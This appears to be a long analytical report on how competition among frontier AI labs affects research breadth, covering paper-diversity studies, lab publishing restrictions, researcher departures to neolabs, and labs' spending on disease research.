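The difference between companies and universities was less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them between 2018 and 2020, using the balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity. All twelve estimates from these measures suggested that companies' research was less diverse, but only three were clearly distinguishable from zero. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities also worked with companies more than almost any others did. Companies may have influenced the universities' choice of topics, or both groups may have preferred deep learning.

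Company papers received about twice as many citations on average, and still received more after adjusting for topic and year. Klinger and colleagues think this influence could narrow the whole field, but they call their analysis descriptive and leave the causal question to later work.

#### The gap in compute

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied who publishes, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as a turning point because that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest unexpectedly showed what deep learning could do on graphics chips. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without that surprise.

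"The De-democratization of AI" (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) compares AI conferences with other computer science conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have published without the rise of deep learning. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than this estimate, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the divergence to unequal access to compute, because the large firms' papers concentrated on deep learning. The comparison would overstate the firms' gain if they moved researchers out of other areas of computer science. The study does not measure the range of topics, although losing many lower-ranked universities could reduce it.

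### Measurements since 2020

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examines about 9,250 papers with attached code from four areas of AI. It measures diversity with Shannon entropy, which rises when papers are spread more evenly over more topics but ignores how different the topics are. University papers were more diverse in all four areas. Papers with at least one company author combined topics in more conventional ways.

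Teams with authors from both companies and universities chose topics much as company teams did. Houssard infers that a single company author can align a project with industry's interests. But companies may also pick university partners who already share their interests, and his data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only about 5 percent of the papers in his sample come from company-only teams, and the sample leaves out work without public code.

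Later studies cover whole fields. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, describe how language models changed the topics at 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that computer science papers have been growing more alike in topic, while physics and mathematics have hardly changed since 2022. It attributes this to computer science already converging on deep learning and generative AI. It also cautions that much of the similarity between papers comes from their standard format.

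Universities and companies may be working together less on AI research. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds unusually little joint work between them in AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, but does not establish whether their topics are also diverging. Researchers do not appear to have repeated the Rao-Stirling measurement for the frontier labs alone. The closest substitutes are two studies of the labs' safety papers.

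### What labs publish about safety

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Approach | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
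| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what a model's internal numbers represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Preventing bad behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detecting and reducing them | 3 |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs | 2 |
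| Unlearning | Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Creating small examples of deception to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Managing risks when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

More than 60 percent of the papers are about human feedback or interpretability. If every pair of the eleven approaches is treated as equally different, the papers score 0.76 on the Rao-Stirling diversity index, compared with 0.91 for an even spread. An even spread would not necessarily be better, since some approaches are more promising than others.

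Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern partly by what companies gain from the research. Training on human feedback makes products more useful and helps a company avoid embarrassing answers. They expected labs to have little extra incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and suggested that governments, charities and universities might have to fund this work. A lab without rivals would still gain from a more helpful chatbot, so the pattern is evidence about commercial incentives in general, not specifically about competition. The mix of research has probably changed since July 2024, because reasoning models and coding agents have made monitoring more urgent.

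*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies, those three labs plus Meta and Microsoft, with six American universities. Their 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 include 1,178 on safety and reliability. Safety and reliability papers make up 15 to 18 percent of the companies' papers and 12 to 13 percent of the universities', depending on whether the published totals already include them. By this count, the companies do not publish proportionally less on safety than the universities.

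Strauss and colleagues are concerned about which safety topics companies study. Companies increasingly work on alignment and testing before release, and less on bias. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because such findings could hurt sales or attract regulators. But the figure for universities, which have no products to protect, was only 6 percent. Strauss and colleagues also point out that only the companies can see how people use their models, which may explain more of the universities' figure.

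### Research that labs do not publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish very little. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and credited OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI and Anthropic with 62 over more than five years. OpenAI's leaders were ranking about 300 projects in 2025, so its papers cover a small part of its research.

Google DeepMind used to be the most open of the three leading labs. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its publishing rules, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reposts part of the story, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often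 had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One scientist said they could not imagine the lab releasing Google's transformer papers now.

DeepMind also held back papers that made Google's models look weak and some that exposed flaws in OpenAI's, as Sherwood News relays. Fear of helping competitors explains the embargo and perhaps the suppression of results unflattering to Google, but not the withholding of criticism of OpenAI, which a rival would normally be glad to publish. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel. Fortune (2026) mentioned the rules again in August 2026, in a story about DeepMind losing staff.

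An embargo of six months only delays a paper, so a later count would still include it. The stricter review is a bigger problem for measuring breadth, because it removes some kinds of paper more than others. For example, a lab that finishes 80 papers on coding agents, 10 on proteins and 10 on weather would score 0.34. If it withheld 70 of the coding papers, the public would see 10 on each topic and the score would rise to 0.67, although the lab's research had not changed. Klinger and colleagues raised the same concern about their own data, because they expected companies to withhold mostly applied work.

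Published safety research has a similar bias. Delaney and colleagues point out that labs can publish interpretability work with little risk, while some robustness research would show attackers how to bypass safeguards. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so labs have a commercial reason to keep them secret. Interpretability's large share of the papers may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to publish.

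Other labs may have different rules from DeepMind's, but labs in general now disclose less about their models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose their training code, dataset sizes or training time. In December 2025 the institute reported on a new study of the industry under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). DeepSeek is an exception because it published the method behind its reasoning model.

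A lab's papers can also make it look more interested in a subject than it is. Counting papers by topic would make OpenAI appear to be turning towards pure mathematics this autumn, although Pachocki had just written that the subject was not a priority.

### Industry and rivalry are separate causes

The studies of company papers support the claim that research involving companies covers fewer topics than research without them. People often cite these studies as evidence that the AI race narrows research, but they don't isolate the effect of competition. They compare companies with universities, which also differ in their customers, data, compute and career rewards. An advertising company with no rivals, for example, would still want better recommendation systems.

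The timing also counts against rivalry as the main cause. Company papers were already less diverse than university papers between 2015 and 2020, when the large technology companies published freely. Klinger and colleagues attribute that openness partly to weak competition, since the companies mostly worked in neighbouring markets. If they are right, much of the gap between companies and universities existed before today's contest over language models began. Rivalry might have widened the gap since, but the newer data do not separate its effect from that of the earlier causes.

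A lab's own diversity score also doesn't show whether it is copying its competitors. If one lab works only on coding agents and another only on proteins, each scores 0, but their combined work scores 0.5. If both labs divide their work equally between the two subjects, each scores 0.5, and so does their combined work. The labs in the second case score higher individually, even though they work on the same subjects in the same proportions.

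A test of rivalry's effect would measure how much the labs' mixes of topics differ each year and check whether the differences shrink after one lab pulls ahead. It would also need universities as a control, because a breakthrough can draw everyone to the same subject. Published papers are now a poor basis for this test, because labs have the most reason to keep secret the projects closest to a rival's products.

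## Researchers who left, and the companies they founded

Published papers leave out the projects that a lab refused to fund, but some of the researchers who proposed them describe them after leaving. People also quit for better pay, to work with different colleagues, or after a quarrel, so a departure is evidence about a lab's research only if the person explains what they could not do there.

### OpenAI's dispute over exploratory research

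The most detailed account of such a dispute is *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), a Financial Times article from February. Ten current and former employees told Criddle that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to improving the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI researchers have to ask top executives for computing "credits". According to several people close to the company, executives had recently rejected many requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted too little compute to test an idea properly. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that over the past year OpenAI had closed other projects unrelated to language models.

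Someone familiar with OpenAI's research plans told Criddle that original, "blue-sky" research was "quite tough" to do there and increasingly political for anyone outside the central teams. A former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets."

Mark Chen rejected this account, saying that foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute, which is true only if foundational research is defined broadly. He also pointed to "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product, and argued that putting research into products brings quicker feedback.

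His reply doesn't settle the complaint, which was about how much compute each project gets. OpenAI could have hundreds of exploratory projects and give most of them too few chips to prove anything.

Former employees blamed a "crazy, cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter, which they said was so expensive that companies stick with what they know. They also said OpenAI could not risk slowing down while Google and Anthropic had stronger models. No other testimony links rivalry to the loss of exploratory research so plainly, and their account matches the shift towards quick projects in Bryan, Lemus and Marshall's model. But the speakers are anonymous and may not represent OpenAI's more than 3,000 employees, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Criddle also reports that OpenAI had to show investors it would earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation.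 It would have needed revenue even without rivals.

### Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham

Criddle names three people who left over the change in strategy, but only Jerry Tworek's complaint was about exploratory research on AI models. Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the work on reasoning models, resigned in January 2026. He told his team he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. A few days later he told Core Memory he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk work there.

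Tworek wanted to work on continual learning. People close to him told Criddle that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

If so, Tworek lost a scientific argument with the chief scientist, which could happen in a lab with no competitors. Competition may still have affected what followed, because a lab with chips to spare can let a respected researcher pursue an idea that its chief scientist doubts. OpenAI backed the work that led to o1 in 2023, when it had a long lead, but refused Tworek when Google was overtaking it. His new idea may also have been weaker than the earlier work.

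Jerry Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and network designs meant to scale better than the transformer, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. These methods would differ from OpenAI's, but the company's goal of being "the most automated AI lab in the world" is close to Pachocki's plan for an automated researcher.

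Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in mental distress, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit told Criddle that she had an "impossible" task. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 after suggesting that OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion. His farewell message, quoted by TechBriefly (2026), describes a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promotion. Both could have faced the same problems at a company with no rivals, since it would still have vulnerable users and a public image to protect.

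### Why the best-known founders left

Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* attributes Ilya Sutskever's resignation from OpenAI to a disagreement over the company's commercial direction. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*).

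Sutskever gave a more modest explanation in a November 2025 podcast interview, quoted in Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. He said he had some promising ideas to investigate and that AI was returning to an "age of research" after five years of scaling up. His plan to release no product before the final one does remove one kind of competitive pressure, because the company has no customers to lose to a rival. Mira Murati gave a similar reason when she resigned as OpenAI's technology chief in September 2024, saying she wanted to do her "own exploration" (Fortune, 2025).

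Yann LeCun and Meta long disagreed over language models and the direction of research. When he announced his departure in November 2025, he said his research had many uses outside Meta's business and would have the most effect at an independent company. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. Meta had paid for his research for about twelve years despite the disagreement, and he left within months of its reorganisation. This suggests that the race for better language models made his position harder.

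In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google with three long-standing colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop. The company builds AI agents that propose experiments, run them and use the results to choose the next ones. About twelve hours after leaving, at an event at Stanford, he answered a question about what he could do outside Google that he could not do inside it. 刘 (2026), in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, reports that he did not criticise Google, and that he said everyone in a small company can concentrate on one goal and a small team with enough money can now rent the kind of computing power that only technology giants used to have.

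Another Chinese account of the event, 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), adds that Dean considered large companies better suited to building infrastructure and paying for long-term research. Dean is one of the most senior people to leave a frontier lab, and he did not claim that long-term work had become impossible there. He had reason to be polite. GeekWire reports that Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power for at least a year. But there is no sign that Google had blocked the project. Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in the previous few weeks, and Pichai reportedly met the founders several times to persuade them to stay.

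### Moves from one rival to another

Two of Google's best-known researchers left for its main competitors in the same week of June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini with Dean and Vinyals, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid billions of dollars to hire Shazeer and his team from a startup, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. The report does not explain why either man left.

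Researchers who join a rival lab remain part of the race. They may move for better pay, stronger models or colleagues they admire. When John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024, Fortune quoted him as writing that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and that he wanted to work alongside people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him. Jan Leike, who also worked on alignment at OpenAI and also went to Anthropic, had given a contradictory account when he resigned three months earlier. ABC News' *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* quotes his complaint that OpenAI let safety "take a backseat to shiny products".

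Some people leave for reasons unrelated to research. Axios reports that several Google employees publicly said they resigned over the company's April 2026 deal to let the US military use its technology.

Researchers who work on science have both left and joined frontier labs. Behnam Neyshabur, who led a team on scientific reasoning at Anthropic, left in December 2025 and co-founded Mirendil to use AI in biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Jumper joined Anthropic about six months later. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was leaving to start a drug-discovery company that had no name or product, and investors were discussing a valuation of $2 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*. Neither Neyshabur's departure nor Jumper's arrival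 is enough on its own to judge whether Anthropic is a good place for scientific work.

### How many neolabs there are, and what they work on

Singh cites a count by The Economist of about 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent of them, or at most ten, had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. The lack of products is weak evidence that these companies are doing long-term research, because most of them are young. A year-old lab may have nothing to sell even if it is hurrying towards a first release.

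Investors' counts are larger. Radical Ventures, which helped lead Discovery Loop's funding round, counts more than 40 neolabs that raised $40 billion over three years. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counts 119 that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The two counts probably differ mostly because the firms define neolabs differently, since the Leonis list includes robotics companies.

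The ten below are those whose aims the press has described most clearly, so they are not a random sample.

| Neolab | What it works on | Money raised | Closest work at a large lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | Agents that run experiments, first in machine learning | $1.2 billion | OpenAI's automated AI researcher |
| Core Automation | Automating its own research with new learning algorithms | Not confirmed | OpenAI's automated AI researcher |
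| Periodic Labs | Automating scientific research | $300 million | Google DeepMind's co-scientist |
| Mirendil | Research in biology and materials science | $175 million, under negotiation | Google DeepMind's co-scientist |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence, with no earlier product | $8 billion | Meta's superintelligence lab, at least in its aim |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | Google DeepMind's world models |
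| Reflection AI | An open-source model | $2 billion | DeepSeek's V4 models |
| Thinking Machines | AI that extends people's judgement, and a tool for customising models | $2 billion | No close match |
| Humans& | AI that helps people work together | $480 million | No close match |
| Flapping Airplanes | A new way of training models | $180 million | No close match |

Four of the ten want to automate research, which is also OpenAI's main long-term project and the core of Anthropic's plan. Many neolabs therefore have goals close to those of the labs their founders left, though their methods look more varied. Mint reports that many top researchers believe systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have reached a dead end, and Core Automation, AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes are all betting on a different technique.

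Investors make the strongest case that neolabs add variety to AI research. Likomanova argues in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, an article for Radical Ventures, that neolabs have the freedom and money to explore ideas that established companies aren't pursuing. The firm's *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* gives the example of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it one token at a time. The firm says large labs are unlikely to pursue them because their existing approach is working so well. But Google showed an experimental diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025.

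#### Does the field become wider?

A neolab adds variety when it takes up work that a frontier lab refused, as Core Automation may do with Tworek's ideas. It adds less when its founders could have done similar work at their old employer. Discovery Loop, for example, first aims to improve its own machine-learning algorithms. Google had already done this kind of work with AlphaEvolve, and it wanted Discovery Loop's founders to stay.

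Departures can also narrow the research at the labs people leave. After LeCun and Tworek left, Meta and OpenAI each had one fewer senior person arguing for something other than today's language models. The industry could become more varied while each large lab becomes less so, and anyone who studied only the large labs would overstate how much the industry's research had narrowed.

Money limits what the new companies can try. The $1.2 billion that Discovery Loop raised would pay for about nine days of OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, and the $23 billion in The Economist's count is less than half of those commitments. Neolabs can test ideas that work at a small scale, but they would have to go back to a large company for chips to test one that needs a very large training run. Alphabet has already invested in Discovery Loop, and Nvidia has put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence.

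Some founders return to the large labs. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025, and two of its other leaders, Luke Metz and Barret Zoph, left for OpenAI in January 2026. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in June 2025. Verdict notes that Meta hired both Tulloch and Gross after failing to buy their companies. If this continues, neolabs may widen the field for only a year or two before competition for researchers draws their staff back to the large labs.

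#### The stories founders tell investors

The Leonis analysis in 新浪科技 compares the pricing of a neolab to an auction of people leaving large companies. Because there is no revenue to examine, investors look at who the founders are, who will join them and how much other investors want to buy. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they sell anything, but clinical trials test their progress at fixed stages. Neolabs have no equivalent tests, so investors rely heavily on the founder's account of why the work needs a new company.

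A founder who says that a large lab had no room for an important idea is also giving investors a reason to fund a small one. The claim may still be true, and Tworek gave his reason before he had announced a company. But this incentive is a reason for caution about statements like those in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), a post that also invites readers to apply for jobs. Dean writes that Discovery Loop's 43 staff are at least ten times as productive per person as people elsewhere, on unspecified metrics, and that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops.

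### Influence from inside

Researchers who stay can also put pressure on their employers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers has gained great influence at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies because so few people can do their work. In 2025, pay for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. On this view, competition for staff pushes labs towards caution, countering the pressure for speed that comes from competing for customers.

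Curi gives several examples:

- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.
- OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California, and employees say they helped to bring about the company's change of attitude to regulation.
- Researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.
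- More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition for "pacing the frontier".

Employees may be claiming too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions are driven by its view of its technology and how quickly it was advancing. People close to the companies said executives had adapted to a political backlash and now expected some regulation, whatever their staff thought.

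These examples concern donations, laws, contracts or the pace of the whole industry, and none shows researchers winning more compute for an exploratory project. Tworek had led one of OpenAI's most important projects and could presumably have found work at any rival, yet he could not get the resources he wanted. One likely reason is that giving one research team more compute leaves less for another, while an executive can change a position on a bill without taking chips from anyone.

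Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Singh reports that Coxon told WIRED "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". He argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first, and he called for more coordination between companies and governments. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. Their support counts for more than another former employee's would, because they had jobs to lose and no startup to promote.

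Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, which proposed the kind of coordination Coxon wanted. Amodei may already have been planning the essay, since the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own incidents had made safety urgent that summer. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that some staff at Anthropic, a lab known for caution, thought rivalry was weakening its safety work, but it does not show which research the lab had neglected.

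Researchers who stay have reasons to keep quiet. They have signed confidentiality agreements, and much of their pay may be in shares they have yet to receive. According to Curi, companies let them criticise rivals and discuss the AI race on X with few restrictions, but don't let them reveal how much compute a project received. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

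## What labs say and spend on curing disease

Confidentiality agreements stop researchers from revealing how much compute a project received. Health spending is easier to follow because companies announce funding rounds and grants, and need a regulator's permission before testing a drug on people. Outsiders can therefore compare what lab leaders promise about curing disease with what they have paid for and delivered.

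### Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs

Demis Hassabis recalled at the University of Cambridge that DeepMind's founders used to describe their mission as first solving artificial intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. He returned to the second step in an August 2026 message to staff, which he and Pichai published alongside Pichai's own. Hassabis named human health as AI's first application and wrote that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases like cancer. Pichai's message mentioned Isomorphic Labs but not disease. Hassabis gained time for medicine by giving up daily control of DeepMind, which has the chips. According to NDTV, few people will report directly to him in his new role.

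AlphaFold is his best evidence that AI can help medicine. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

In a 2021 meeting, Hassabis's team was planning a website that would predict protein structures on request. In a spring 2026 interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, transcribed by Versolexis, he recalls working out on his phone that they could predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins within a year and give the results away. At the speed he remembers, ten seconds per protein, the work would take about 63 machines a year, a small job for Google. More than 3 million researchers now use AlphaFold, according to Fortune (2026).

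#### From a protein's shape to a drug

Knowing a protein's shape is an early step in making a drug. Chemists also have to find a molecule that attaches tightly to the right part of the protein but not to the body's other proteins, since that can cause side effects. Hassabis started Isomorphic in 2021 to work on these steps. Its software designs a molecule, predicts how it will attach to the target and to other proteins, then changes it and tries again. Chemists make and test only the most promising designs.

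MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs' current system correctly predicted where a small molecule would sit about half the time on the test cases least like its training data, compared with a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The gap was smaller on familiar structures. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* points out that these are the company's own results, which nobody has independently replicated.

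The Economist counted 17 candidate molecules in October 2026. Hassabis spoke of 18 or 19 drug programmes in spring 2026 and more than 20 in November. The numbers may differ because a programme can run for some time before it has a candidate molecule.

Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds: $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November. Alphabet invested in all three, but outside investors led them. Eli Lilly and Novartis paid a combined $82.5 million upfront for research partnerships. The three rounds total less than 4 percent of Alphabet's planned infrastructure spending for 2026.

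#### Promised and actual trial dates

Isomorphic has not announced a human trial yet. Hassabis said in 2025 that the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports. He later told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical trials, the laboratory and animal tests that come before human trials, according to Quartz (2026).

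In November he declined to give a new date. He said regulatory submissions were on track and that he would have more to announce in 2027, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*. A first trial in 2026 therefore looks unlikely.

Even the company's preclinical progress is unclear. Fortune wrote in February that Isomorphic was already in preclinical trials, and The Pharma Letter reported in mid-2026 that several candidates were in the final studies before a company asks permission to test a drug on people. Yet in November Isomorphic said it was near preclinical studies for its first cancer programme. "Preclinical" may mean anything from a test in a dish to a formal safety study.

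The missed dates suggest optimistic forecasting more than neglect. Hassabis says an average drug takes about ten years to develop, so five years without a trial is not unusual. But the missed dates are evidence against his forecast, in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), that AI could shorten discovery to months within a couple of years.

### "In the lab for longer"

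In his best-known remark about competition, Hassabis told The Guardian that, given the choice, he would have kept AI "in the lab for longer" and worked on more projects like AlphaFold. He said this might have led to a cure for cancer. *AI Will Be ‘10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reported on the interview on 5 August 2025, and Fanatical Futurist (2025) reposted the text that November.

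Abram put the remark to him in spring 2026 and asked what had been gained and lost in the change since ChatGPT. He said that in his ideal world the best scientists would have built AGI together, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share. They would have understood each step before taking the next, even if it took a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, specialised systems like AlphaFold could have led to cures, new materials and new sources of energy.

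Instead, he said, the labs are in a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into". He also listed benefits: faster progress, public access to technology only three to six months behind what the labs have, and millions of users who find faults that a company's own testers miss. In June, at an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a race to the bottom among the top labs and called for regulation that could keep pace.

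This is the most direct statement by the head of a frontier lab that competition changed the order of his work. But he named no disease project that Google had stopped to make room for Gemini. He also explained that researchers had expected AI to need one to three more breakthroughs to handle language, and the transformer and some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough. General models would therefore probably have attracted more effort even without rivals.

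DeepMind kept building specialised biology systems during the race, including AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is likely to be harmful. In *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026), a former employee describes him as rarely seen in the Gemini area of the London office. One person's complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests that Gemini was not taking up all of his time.

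### OpenAI and its foundation

Announcing plans in March 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that AI would help discover cures for diseases, "perhaps the most important way to increase quality of life long-term", according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion. To run its work on disease, OpenAI hired Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

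| Date | Amount | Purpose | What the foundation had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Various grants, including two for AI safety | Paid |
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and "AI resilience", which covers safety and biological threats | Pledged, with no time frame |
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community nonprofits, to use as they wished | Granted |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | All of its programmes, over a year | Pledged |
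| April 2026 | More than $100 million | Alzheimer's research at six institutions | Was finalising the grants |
| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Public datasets for health research | Announced the grants |
| September 2026 | $40 million | Data for personalised cancer vaccines at the University of North Carolina | Announced the grant |

The early figures come from WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) and Observer. The Alzheimer's figure comes from Batycka, and the vaccine grant figure comes from ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). The vaccine grant may be part of the $125 million, since the foundation announced both on the same day.

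The health grants therefore total at least $225 million to $265 million. That is a large sum for medical researchers, but less than two days of OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026. Almost all the money from 2025 went to community groups, so the foundation did not begin spending substantially on disease until 2026.

It is less clear how much money has reached researchers. The OpenAI Foundation described itself as "well on our way" to the $1 billion without giving a total. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, and its figures do not separate health from other causes.

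The grants are also weak evidence of OpenAI's own research agenda. They go to universities and nonprofits, so the foundation can pay for Alzheimer's research while the company moves its chips and staff to coding agents. The company has cut back on its health agents and, according to 智东西, its AI-for-science projects. Kevin Weil, who ran the OpenAI for Science group, left in April 2026 and said the company was spreading the group's work among other research teams.

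Spreading scientists among other teams can strengthen their work or end it, and outsiders can't tell which happened at OpenAI. The company's mathematical results this autumn show that some of its scientific work continued. But they are weak evidence that its work on disease also continued, because mathematics doesn't require patients or laboratories.

### Anthropic and the disputed enzyme

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a more detailed forecast than Altman's. Amodei expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, which he thought could prevent or cure most infectious diseases and eliminate most cancers. The five to ten years begin once AI is smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most relevant fields, so nobody can check the forecast yet. He also accepted that slow experiments, missing data and clinical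 trials would hold progress back.

Anthropic sells Claude for Life Sciences, a version launched in October 2025 that connects to scientific databases and laboratory software. In April 2026 the company reportedly bought Coefficient Bio, a small biotechnology startup, for about $400 million in shares, and John Jumper of AlphaFold joined Anthropic that summer. Unlike Alphabet, it has no drug company whose programmes outsiders can count. Its investments in biology could lead to treatments, or equally to better software to sell to drug companies.

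On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and some can cut DNA. The Economist reports that Amodei presented the discovery as a potential successor to CRISPR, the standard gene-editing technique, and as evidence that AI-powered biology is on an "exponential trend".

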